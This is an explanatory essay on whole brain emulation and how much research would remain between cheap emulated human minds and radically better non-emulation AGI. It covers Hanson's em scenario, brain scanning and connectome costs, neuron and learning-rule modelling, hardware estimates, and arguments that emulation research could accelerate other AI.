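# The research gap between cheap brain emulations and radically better AGI

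## The two bodies of knowledge and the distance between them

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a computer model of a particular person's brain that is accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has done it for a human being. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls a working emulation of a human mind an "em", and since the 1990s he has explored what would happen if ems were the first machines able to do almost any human job. Cheap ems would soon do most paid work. If researchers then had little left to discover before they could build something much better than an em, another kind of artificial intelligence would soon replace ems, but if they had a great deal left to discover, an economy run by ems could last a long time.

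### Ems and other kinds of AI

The standard early account of the idea is a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, borrow the word "emulation" from computer science and set it against "simulation". A simulation reproduces what a system does, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal steps that cause the system to do it. Their strict version describes a system by its state x, a rule f that updates the state at each step given some input I, and a rule g that turns the state into an output O:

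x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first only if its update rule F is also the same as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Even an near-exact copy of a brain would probably fail the simulation test, because the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the original might have done whatever the model does.

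The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the work into three stages: recording the activity of a living brain, taking the brain apart to map its structure, and combining both kinds of data in a working model. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, that large language models are brain simulators "in a sense", but that an emulation has to replicate the architecture that produced the behaviour (*How far are we from a human brain simulation*).

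Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means software with general ability at or above the human level. A good em would qualify, so "non-em AGI" here means any AGI that is not a copy of a scanned brain, such as a language model that reached human-level general ability. The shared terms "neurons" and "neural networks" can mislead, because modern AI architectures differ fundamentally from brains, according to the report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025).

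Brain-inspired AI borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any individual's brain. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) call this approach NeuroAI in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, and judge that neuroscience and AI remain only loosely connected. Older texts use the term "neuromorphic AI", sometimes with a narrower meaning. The *Neuromorphic AI* reference page on the online forum LessWrong reserves the term for systems that take most of their functionality from the human brain and whose creators may understand them only well enough to run them. Such a system would have origins similar to an em's, but it would have no particular person's memories or skills, and it counts as non-em AGI if it reaches human level.

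### Copying a program nobody understands

Suppose an insurance company still calculates its pensions with a program from the 1970s. The programmers are dead, the documentation is missing, and the last machine that can run the program is failing. The company could hire someone to watch the program run, figure out its rules and write a new program that follows them. Or it could hire someone to write an emulator, which makes a modern computer behave like the old machine. The emulator's author must know what each of the old processor's instructions does to memory, and she needs an exact copy of the program, but she doesn't need to know anything about pensions. The old program will then run on the new computer, probably much faster, with all its errors intact. But the company will understand the program's rules no better than before, which will matter when the law changes and it has to alter them.

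Hanson drew this comparison between porting software and rewriting it in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and repeated it after his book on ems came out, in an interview in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. For a brain, the counterpart of the processor's instruction set is what signals small parts such as synapses and cells receive and how their states change in response. Someone who knew this for every type of cell, and had a good enough scan and a big enough computer, could run the whole brain without knowing why it thinks.

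In the notation above, the emulator has to recover f, while the designer of a non-em AGI may use any F and G that make the system do good work. The designer has much more freedom but no finished original to copy. Machine learning has also complicated Hanson's contrast since 1994. Developers of a language model choose an architecture, a body of data and an objective, and an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. They don't write out the model's rules of thought, so non-em AGI might also arrive without anyone understanding its insides. Its developers do have to know which architectures and training methods lead to general ability, and they could not learn that from a complete map of somebody's synapses, at least not directly.

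The comparison makes emulation look easier than it is in one respect. Engineers wrote a manual for the old processor and designed it so that programmers would never have to think about individual electrons. The brain has no manual, and it is an open question whether it has a level of detail below which everything can safely be ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. They also concede that emulation would take some understanding of function, because researchers must recognise which data matter and be able to test whether a model works. They claim only that this falls far short of understanding how a mind arises from its parts.

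If that is right, a world could have ems and still be unable to improve on them much. Hanson (2016) assumes this in *The Age of Em*, where brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. The Bayesian Investor blog's 2016 review of the book, also titled *The Age of Em*, describes this assumption and a related one, that intelligence is very hard to build from scratch, as the most uncertain in the scenario.

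### The first em, the cheap em and what comes after

The first em might matter a great deal to science but hardly at all to the economy. "A working emulation" can mean any of several achievements, which Sandberg and Bostrom arrange on a scale. The lowest levels are a parts list of the brain, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is yet an emulation. Next comes a model that shows brain-like activity such as sleeping and waking states, then one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and then one that is recognisably a particular individual. A further level is a model that can fill a social role, such as by doing all the tasks of some normal human job. Emulations of only part of a brain are not on the scale. Hanson's em has to be an individual who can do a job.

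Even that is not enough to change the economy, because employers will go on hiring people if an hour of an em's work needs ten thousand dollars of computing. The second milestone is the cheap em, which costs no more to run per hour of human-equivalent work than a typical human wage. Hanson's early essay put the turning point, the "dawn" of its subtitle, at when investors find it profitable to create uploads, his term for ems at the time. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he starts counting from when ems are as cheap as the median human worker.

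The third milestone is radically better AGI, meaning non-em AGI good and cheap enough to displace ems from most of their work. This is harder than matching a human, and it gets harder as ems get cheaper. Hanson expects competition among copies to push almost all wages down to within a factor of about four of the cost of renting the hardware. If an hour of em work sells for one dollar, software that does the same work for ten dollars an hour can't displace ems, even though it would have undercut a human who charges thirty.

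The knowledge gap is the research still needed for radically better AGI when cheap ems first exist, so it runs from the second milestone to the third. Measuring from the first em would include years when ems were too expensive to affect much and research on other AI went on as before. Because this research continues, a long wait between the first em and cheap ems shortens the gap, even if the wait is only for computers to fall in price.

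If radically better AGI comes before cheap ems, there is no emulation era, and any remaining research is on the emulation side. Strong software alone does not reverse the order in this way. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson describes a world where computers have already taken many mental jobs from humans, and he expects cheap ems to win many of those jobs back because they would run on the same fast hardware as their competitors. He thinks the scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after their arrival. Software that beats ems at most of what they can do, at the price ems charge, would rule it out.

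Progress toward brain emulation is much easier to measure than progress toward radically better AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulation has a well-defined goal, while AI had no clear metric of the distance to success. Researchers can at least count the neurons they have yet to scan, but they have no comparable list of the parts they still need for a mind much better than a human one.

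### Hanson's scenario

*The Age of Em* assumes that ems will arrive and asks what kind of society they would form, using standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says that he analyses the world "at least for a while" if ems are the first cheap human-level AI. He guesses that they will arrive within roughly a century, when other AI is still less than halfway to human level. In the book's scenario, employers repeatedly copy the few hundred or thousand people best suited to em work. Most ems live in a handful of dense cities, work in virtual offices and earn little more than it costs to run them. The typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human.

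The economy in this scenario doubles about every month, perhaps faster, against about every fifteen years today, mainly because workers stop being scarce. Raising and educating a human worker takes some twenty years, but a factory could make the hardware for another em as quickly as it makes any other machine. Hanson bases his estimate of the doubling time partly on how long today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass, and partly on history. He estimates that the economy of human foragers doubled about every quarter of a million years and that of farmers about every thousand, and that each era since the first humans has lasted roughly seven to ten doublings. Ten monthly doublings take less than a year, which is the rough basis for his guess that the em era might last a calendar year or two. Hanson calls such extrapolations poorly understood regularities from a few data points,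 and he also has a separate argument from the pace of AI research. He notes in *A Post-Em-Era Hint* that the same year or two might seem like millennia to typical ems.

*Why Age of Em Will Happen* raises Hanson's estimate that the book will prove a useful guide to 80%, up from at least 5%. A later post, quoted in the critical reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is less specific, allowing that the next great economic transition may come from ems or from "more alien forms" of AI. In *The Age of EM*, Hanson (2026) was still presenting the scenario to an audience in Puerto Rico.

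The book's analysis depends on a wide gap between cheap ems and better AGI. Some readers accept that ems may come first but object that better AGI would follow within hours. If it took five hours, an economy that doubles monthly would grow by about half of one percent in that time. No cities would be built, and an em at the typical speed would live through about seven months, too short for a career, let alone for founding a culture. There would be no em era for the book to describe.

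### Four units for one gap

People who disagree about the width of the gap often state it in different units. Some count years of research at today's pace. Hanson usually counts economic doublings, and he has offered bets on what share of world income ems will earn within some number of doublings after they become cheap. People who argue that better AGI would arrive within hours tend to count researcher-years, the number of researchers multiplied by the years each one works. Both sides sometimes use subjective time, which is calendar time multiplied by an em's speed relative to a human.

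Two ways of estimating how long ems would take to develop radically better AGI can give very different answers. Suppose it is thirty years away at today's pace, with a thousand people working on it. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, thirty years is two doublings, which would take two months in an em economy that doubles monthly. But thirty years of work by a thousand people is also 30,000 researcher-years. Divided among 30,000 ems, each running a thousand times as fast as a human, that work would take a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. To those ems, the two months would feel like about 167 years and the nine hours like one year.

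These answers all describe the same missing knowledge. Converting years to economic doublings assumes that AI research speeds up exactly as much as the rest of the economy. Converting through researcher-years assumes that the thirty-thousandth researcher is as useful as the first, and that researchers who think faster never have to wait for experiments. Someone who says "months" and someone who says "hours" may agree entirely about what remains to be discovered and differ only about these assumptions, so an estimate of the gap is hard to interpret without knowing which unit it was converted from.

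Subjective time is the hardest of the four to pin down, because ems would run at different speeds. Hanson's range runs from at least a million times faster than a human to a million times slower, so an era of two calendar years would last two million years for an em at the fast end and about a minute for one at the slow end. Some could be slower still. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's estimate, based on the relative costs of computing and memory, of the speed below which storing an em's mind costs more than running it, so that slowing down further saves almost nothing. His middle guess was a ten-billionth of the human rate. An em living at that pace since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about one year. "Millennia of subjective time" therefore describes typical working ems, who run at about a thousand times human speed, and it indicates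 how much research gets done only if the researchers run at that speed too.

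## What must be learned to emulate a human brain cheaply

The knowledge gap starts when ems become cheap, so its size depends partly on what researchers have to learn before then. Much of the work is measurement, such as photographing every synapse, the junction at which one neuron signals to another, and much is engineering, such as building faster microscopes and larger computers. But some of it is learning how brains compute, which would also help someone design a better mind. The gap would therefore be smaller if a team had to work out what the brain's parts do, and which of them matter, than if it reached cheap ems almost entirely by measurement and engineering.

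### Preserving and scanning a brain

Nobody can scan a living brain in enough detail, so the process starts with a dead one. Researchers preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each slice. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, can be at most about 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

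Electron microscopes reach this resolution easily, but they are slow. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* cites an estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that twenty of them running continuously for five years could scan a mouse brain. That is 100 microscope-years for about 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain has some 2,400 times the volume, so at the same rate it would take 240,000 microscope-years, or twelve years with 20,000 microscopes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the Trust put the cost of imaging the mouse brain at $200–300 million, which scales to roughly $500–700 billion for a human brain. Both human-brain figures assume that microscopes get no faster or cheaper, which is probably too pessimistic, since one group has already matched the speed of new microscopes with refurbished ones at a tenth of the price.

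Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue until its synapses are big enough to see with a light microscope, so it doesn't need an electron microscope. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. A human brain expanded 24-fold in each direction would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes. One version of the technique, LICONN, imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of original tissue in six and a half hours. At that rate, a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. This is slower than electron microscopy, but LICONN used a standard laboratory microscope. Faster light microscopes collect voxels 56 times as quickly, though at too coarse a resolution to trace every neuron. If engineers could reach that speed at LICONN's resolution, about 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. At around $200,000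 each, they would cost $3.2 billion, not counting staff, chemicals and data storage.

Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain run from a few billion dollars to several hundred billion, and almost all of the difference comes from engineering. Very little of the work requires a theory of the brain, except deciding what to look for. Electron microscope images show the shapes of cells but hardly any of their chemistry, and receptor proteins that do different things can look the same. With expansion microscopy, researchers can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins, but they have to choose which ones. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of these labels instead of a few. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that later found it needed another protein could not scan the same person again. Researchers would therefore want to know a good deal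 about how neurons work before scanning anyone they hoped to emulate.

### Tracing the wiring

To turn a stack of brain images into a connectome, which is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them, software has to follow each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons that don't touch, so human proofreaders look for these errors. Proofreading the connectome of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, took 33 person-years. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, but a large mouse neuron, which branches far more, can take 40 hours.

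For this reason, proofreading looked until recently like the most expensive part of the enterprise. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money. The cost has since fallen to about $100 per neuron for small animals, but Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 trillion, most of the world's annual output. For a human connectome to cost about a billion dollars, the total cost across all steps would have to fall to one cent per neuron.

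The price may well fall a long way, because the task resembles others that machine learning has solved. PATHFINDER, a system from Google Research, learned what a plausible neuron looks like from thousands of human-checked examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. Its developers report that it lets proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* notes that this result comes from a preprint, relied on unusually good images, and would have to hold for other data too. The non-profit E11 Bio instead gives every neuron its own random combination of about twenty proteins, so that researchers using a microscope can recognise two distant fragments as the same cell without tracing the fibre between them. E11 does this by genetically engineering the living animal, which makes the method much harder to use on people.

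If proofreading becomes automatic but microscopes and storage stay at current prices, Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. Proofreading can be automated without understanding what neurons do, because the software only has to recognize what they look like. Researchers could therefore finish a human connectome and be hardly any closer to explaining thought. They have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 and still can't build a convincing simulation of the worm from it.

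### Why fast signals are easier than learning

The next step gives each neuron and synapse in the map a set of equations. One of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with electrical charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here u is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and u drops back to a resting value. More detailed models track the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, based on experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre. Still more detailed models divide the neuron into compartments, so that one branch can respond differently from another.

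Nobody knows which of these models is detailed enough, but the question looks answerable. An experimenter can inject a current into a neuron, record the response within milliseconds, and repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon, so errors in a model's predictions show up immediately. A 2021 study by Holler and colleagues also found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which is some evidence that structure alone can supply missing values. Researchers will need many more such shortcuts because they can't measure everything directly. A detailed neuron model can have 50,000 adjustable parameters, which would make about four quadrillion for a human brain, and no one has ever recorded the activity of 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

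A brain also changes as it works, and here the difficulties are of another kind. Over minutes to weeks synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish, and learning and long-term memory depend on the rules by which they do so. The best-known candidate for such an update rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If Δt is the time by which the receiving neuron's spike follows the sending neuron's, the strength w of the synapse changes by

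Δw = A₊·exp(−Δt/τ₊) when Δt is positive
Δw = −A₋·exp(Δt/τ₋) when Δt is negative

A synapse gets stronger if its signal seems to have helped cause the receiving neuron's spike, and weaker if the signal arrived after the spike. This rule works for isolated pairs of spikes in a laboratory dish, but it fails when neurons fire quickly or in bursts, as they do in a living brain. Researchers have proposed corrections that account for several spikes at once or for calcium flowing into the cell. No one knows whether any of these would hold in a brain during everyday activity.

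To find out how synapses change, researchers would have to watch particular synapses for hours or days, along with the molecules that change them. But every method that can image a whole circuit in enough detail kills the tissue, so it gives only a single snapshot. With enough snapshots of different circuits, researchers might work out the rules for these changes, but it would be much easier to watch one circuit over time.

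The obvious solution is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each in a known way, and chemically fix different dishes at different times. If each experiment costs about $100, a million would cost $100 million, much less than a scan, and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of experiments is closer to what is needed, because that depends on how many kinds of neuron follow different rules and how much the rules vary with hormones, sleep and the activity of neighbouring cells. Neurons may also behave differently in a dish than in a brain.

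One argument that an em's update rules must be very accurate draws on the effects of drugs and sleep loss. People can lose a surprising amount of brain tissue and still talk sensibly, but a small dose of a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, can stop them forming memories, and a few nights without sleep can do similar damage. By analogy, an em with slightly wrong update rules might seem normal for an hour and then learn and feel like someone on a strange drug. The analogy is suggestive but imperfect, because benzodiazepines act by strengthening fast inhibitory signals between neurons. Their effect on memory therefore shows that learning is sensitive to errors in fast signalling as much as to errors in the update rules.

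Most present models avoid the problem by freezing the synapses, so every connection keeps its initial strength. A frozen em might still have some value. People with severe amnesia can hold a conversation, and an employer could restart the same copy for every short task. But it couldn't remember in the afternoon what a client had told it in the morning, and nobody knows how many minutes its behaviour would stay plausible. Hanson's ems learn on the job and have careers lasting decades, so they need working update rules. Finding these rules is also the part of the pipeline closest to explaining how brains learn, and AI developers might find uses for them before anyone has an em.

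### What worm, fly and mouse models can do

*C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and computers have been fast enough to simulate them since the 1980s. The longest-running attempt, OpenWorm, began in 2011. It combines models of the nervous system and the body and can produce basic crawling, but in the version the report describes, signals run only from the neurons to the muscles, so the simulated worm can't sense its position. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, also sends sensory feedback to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards a simulated chemical much as a real one does, but it does little else. Its builders had single-cell recordings for only five representative neurons and used them to estimate the rest.

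Real worms learn to associate smells with food, sleep, search for mates and change their habits when hungry. Models can't yet do this, partly because the wiring diagram leaves things out. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy predicted. Much of the difference came from chemicals that drift between neurons without passing through synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 short proteins called neuropeptides, which carry many of these signals, and the report found no simulation that included them.

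Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what a worm's neurons would do next, without modeling the biology. The predictions held up for about 20 steps of roughly 0.7 seconds each. The team estimated that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Researchers who don't know the rules governing the neurons can make up for it with data, but even for 300 neurons they would need about thirty times as much as existed in 2024.

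Results from the fly are more encouraging for people who hope that emulation will need little understanding. Philip Shiu and colleagues took the connectome of an adult fly and gave each of more than 127,000 neurons the same simple leaky integrate-and-fire model. They used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. They then adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, so that stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in a neuron that helps extend the proboscis. The model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming, including some that the team tested in real flies afterwards. It wasn't obvious beforehand that a model based on wiring and one adjustable number would predict so many results correctly.

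But these were short reflexes, where a signal enters through known sensory neurons and leaves through known motor neurons a moment later. Unlike a living fly's brain, the rest of the model brain is silent unless something stimulates it. Its dopamine neurons excite their neighbours like any others, and it has no way to learn. The model supports the claim that fast signalling is tractable but provides almost no evidence about update rules.

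Emulating a circuit can require understanding what it does when some measurements are missing. When Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system, they knew the circuit's wiring but not how strong its synapses were or how quickly its cells responded. They assumed that the circuit's function is to detect motion, so they trained the model to detect motion in film clips, and many of its neurons ended up responding like their real counterparts. This method can fill in missing measurements, but only if someone already knows the circuit's function. For most of the human cortex, nobody could specify that function precisely enough to train a model to perform it.

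Several groups have also built virtual fly bodies, which are easy to mistake for emulations. A 2025 model by Vaxenburg and colleagues walks, makes sharp turns in flight and steers through winding trenches. Its controller is an artificial neural network that learned by trial and error and by imitating real flies, not a copy of a fly's brain. Another virtual body, NeuroMechFly, has used the connectome-based visual model to follow another fly, but simpler controllers moved its legs. A video of a digital fly walking therefore doesn't show how much of the walking emulated neurons produced. To claim an embodied emulation convincingly, researchers would need to show that silencing a neuron in the model changes the virtual fly's behaviour in the same way as silencing that neuron in a real fly.

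Models of the mouse brain are much further behind, mainly because so little of its wiring has been mapped. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and proofreaders have fully checked only about 2% of its neurons. Billeh and colleagues modelled some 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex in 2020 by inferring the connections from statistics. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, used similar methods to model up to 4.2 million neurons of a rat. Neither model has a body or can do anything a rodent does.

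Even good results in mice would leave open whether a particular person can be emulated. Two worms of the same age and sex may differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, and researchers will have to pool data from many animals, and later many people, to get enough. Schons therefore expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories. A generic emulation could be a triumph for neuroscience, but it would not know a profession, and Hanson's scenario requires copies of people who do, such as accountants.

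### What an hour of thought would cost

The closest simulation to human scale so far was run in 2024 at Fudan University in Shanghai. It simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and used an MRI scan of the project leader's brain to guess the wiring. Simulating five minutes of activity took about ten hours, mostly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. The simulation also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, and a human brain has several times as many.

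Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest kind of neuron would take about 20,000 chips, assuming much better hardware than the Fudan team had. He estimates that the chips would still spend most of their time moving data. He bases this figure on a need for one to three petabytes of memory and about ten quintillion calculations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one to three petabytes would take about 12,500 to 37,500 of them.

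Suppose, optimistically, that 20,000 such chips could run an em at human speed and that each rents for $2 an hour, about the going rate early in 2026. An hour of the em's thought then costs $40,000. The median American worker earns about $25 an hour, so the em is 1,600 times too expensive. Ten halvings of the cost would bring it down to $39, and the eleventh to about $20. The number of halvings changes surprisingly little if the assumptions are wrong by a factor of two or even five:

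| Chips per em | Cost of an hour's thought | Wage to match | Halvings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $25 | 9.6 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $25 | 10.6 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $25 | 11.6 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $200 | 7.6 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $5 | 13.0 |

The $200 row shows why the first customers would probably want copies of surgeons or star engineers rather than average workers. The $5 row matters because much of the world earns far less than Americans do, so the meaning of "as cheap as a human" depends on which human the emulation is compared with.

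These estimates leave out learning. If every synapse also had to keep a record of its recent activity so that the computer could apply update rules, the computer might need twice the memory, which adds one more halving. The uncertainty about biological detail is much larger. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates of the computing power for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on whether the model has to include only neurons and synapses or chemistry at a much finer scale. That range is a factor of 10¹⁵, or about fifty halvings, compared with eleven in the example. Those eleven are only meaningful if fairly simple neurons turn out to be enough.

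### Cheaper chips or simpler brains

Given time, better hardware alone could supply the eleven halvings. The report compares two supercomputers twenty years apart, Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in the United States in 2024. Processing power grew about 42,400-fold between them, but memory only 540-fold. Assuming the price of such machines stayed the same, a 1,600-fold improvement at that pace would take about 23 years for memory and 14 for processing. Memory is the tighter limit for an em because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, even when the synapse is inactive. Waiting for better chips doesn't add to our understanding of minds, so it narrows the knowledge gap only by giving other AI research more time and better hardware.

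Better programming can help too. Ten quintillion calculations a second would need about 150,000 H100s at their speed on ordinary arithmetic, so the 20,000 chips in the example already assume some efficiency gains. The largest gain probably comes from skipping idle synapses. A typical simulation takes ten thousand steps per second, but a neuron in the cortex fires only a few times per second on average, so nearly all the updates only calculate how old signals fade. Because exponential decay has an exact formula, the program can leave a synapse alone until the next spike arrives and then calculate all the fading in one step. This gives the same answer with far fewer calculations. But it doesn't reduce the memory needed, so after a certain point it no longer reduces the number of chips.

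The other route is to simulate less of the brain. Synapses vary enormously in strength, and if an em could lose the weakest 90% without noticeable harm, its memory needs would fall roughly tenfold. That equals more than three halvings, or about seven years of the hardware progress described above. Researchers might also find that a single compartment per neuron is enough in the cerebellum, or that most neuropeptides matter only for digestion. More ambitiously, they might replace a whole brain region with a compact program that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.

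Each such discovery helps show which parts of the brain do the thinking, which a designer of non-em AGI would also want to know. How much researchers learn varies greatly. A team could delete synapses at random, check whether the em still passes a set of tests, and keep the changes that did no harm. They would have an em that is cheaper to run and a list of things that don't matter, but no explanation. They could also train an artificial network to imitate a brain region without learning how either works. But anyone who could write the compact program by hand would have to understand the region, and would be some way towards being able to improve it.

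Hanson's 2008 blog post *Emulations Go Foom* describes this stage as mostly cutting corners. He imagines the project with the first working em trying one saving after another, checking each time that the em stays sane. He expects the first several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and further ones to be hard. A thousandfold saving is ten halvings, so if he is right, this alone would soon nearly close the gap in the example. He also expects most of the gains to come from many small improvements, and only a few from important insights. If so, ems could become cheap without their makers learning very much, and the knowledge gap would stay wide. Easy savings of this size are plausible if the first em simulates far more than it needs to, but much less plausible if it already uses the simplest neurons that work.

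### Which technology is ready last

An em needs a scan, models of the cells and a computer. The time between the first em and cheap ems depends on which of the three is ready last, a point Hanson raised in the same 2008 discussion.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will already have a scan and good models when a computer can finally run them. They will probably not wait until running an em is cheap. The first em will run on the largest computer in the world, perhaps very slowly, and at a price no employer would pay. Ordinary progress in hardware will then lower the price over years or decades, and everybody will be able to foresee this. AI researchers can use that time to work on alternatives, and neuroscientists can study a small number of very expensive ems, so the gap would be narrower by the time ems become cheap.

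If cell models come last instead, computers may already be fast enough to run a brain for less than a wage by the time a laboratory finds the missing update rules. The first working em is then cheap, or becomes cheap within months, so researchers have hardly any time to learn from expensive ems.

A late scan would have much the same effect, even though scanning a human may cost $100 billion. Each person has to be scanned only once, and the em can then be copied as many times as there are computers to run it. If a million copies each work 2,000 hours a year for five years, a $100 billion scan adds $10 to the cost of each hour of work. With ten million copies, it adds $1. The price of scanning would therefore limit the number of different people who became ems far more than the total number of ems.

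Cell models currently look most likely to arrive last, after scanning and computing. Schons considers the shortage of data for setting neurons' parameters to be the central challenge, ahead of storage and computing. The worm is good evidence for this. Its connectome was mapped four decades ago and any laptop can simulate its 300 neurons, so a lack of scans or computing power can't explain why there is still no faithful digital worm. Data centres with 100,000 H100s already have enough memory to hold at least a simplified human brain, but we don't have the update rules for any species.

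That suggests a short delay and a wide gap, but the order could still change, because how much computing an em needs depends on what researchers learn about cells. If they discover that a neuron needs hundreds of compartments, the eleven halvings become seventeen or eighteen, and computing power becomes the last requirement to be met. They may well learn this from flies or mice, long before anyone scans a person.

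## Whether research on emulation would produce other AI first

If cell models are the last part of an em to be completed, much of the work before then will be finding out how neurons signal and learn. Neuroscientists will study this in worms, flies and mice and publish their results, which AI developers can use before emulation is complete. For example, a developer can put a learning rule that works in a mouse into a system of her own design and use ordinary engineering wherever the biology is still missing. If that is enough to reach human-level ability, emulation research will have helped non-em AGI arrive before ems.

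The people who have worked out this argument in most detail are concerned with AI safety. Many of them would like ems to come first, because a copied human would have human values, but they fear that trying to build ems would produce other AI first.

### Partial copies

The fullest recent version of this argument is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its main concept is the partial brain emulation, a working software copy of some part or function of the brain that falls short of a whole person. The essay uses the term broadly enough to include a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron, which can't speak or think. It also includes the tools and knowledge for making such a simulation.

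The author argues that researchers will finish some pieces of an em long before others, because some brain regions are much easier to reach than others, rare cell types are harder to sample than common ones, and a millisecond of activity is easier to record than a week of slow change. Even a well-funded project would probably solve many of the pieces and then stall. The author expects years of noisy, expensive, partial results, and finds it very implausible that a scanner would yield nothing for the first 95% of its development and then a complete brain, which would leave nothing for anyone else to use along the way. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would mostly help people who are building other AI.

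A team that stalls can still train a model to do whatever the missing part does, much as Lappalainen and colleagues trained their fly circuit to detect motion. The author thinks this is how emulation turns into AI development. Usefulness is far easier to measure than whether a system works as a particular person's brain does, so training will tend to add ability without making the system more like that person. The result might match a human for thirty seconds and then diverge, because its learning rules are as effective as human ones but different. The team would also have shown AI companies how to combine pieces of a brain with machine learning.

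The author rejects several ways to keep emulation research from producing other AI first. A team could copy only the fast electrical signals and leave out learning, but the author guesses that an emulated human who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a current language model. The team could work in secret, but a project this large and long would probably leak. Or it could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. One reader objected that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author replied that the danger was that someone else would take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it.

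Cost makes blind copying, the last scenario, less of a shortcut to other AI than it seems. A piece of simulated tissue is as expensive to run as the emulation it came from, and a human-sized one might cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour at today's prices. Training it would take many hours, and whatever made those hours affordable would make ems cheaper too.

Some groups want the partial results of emulation research. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists says the company wants data to "support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

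It is less clear that the pieces would be useful. The author argues that a partial emulation that can't do anything useful can't be close to a full em, and that others will adopt one that has useful abilities. But a brain's abilities might depend on nearly all of its parts being in place at once, just as half of the insurance company's old program would not calculate half of the pensions. The author, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, accepts that partial emulations may be much harder to reuse than the essay assumes.

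### A simple learner and a complicated adult

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, has a more specific reason to expect one piece to be very useful. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he asks whether better brain maps would make the arrival of superhuman AGI go better or worse. His answer depends on a theory that the brain has two kinds of parts. In this theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other things, such as generate the drives and rewards that the learning parts respond to. He also thinks the cortex is fairly uniform, with much the same algorithm running throughout.

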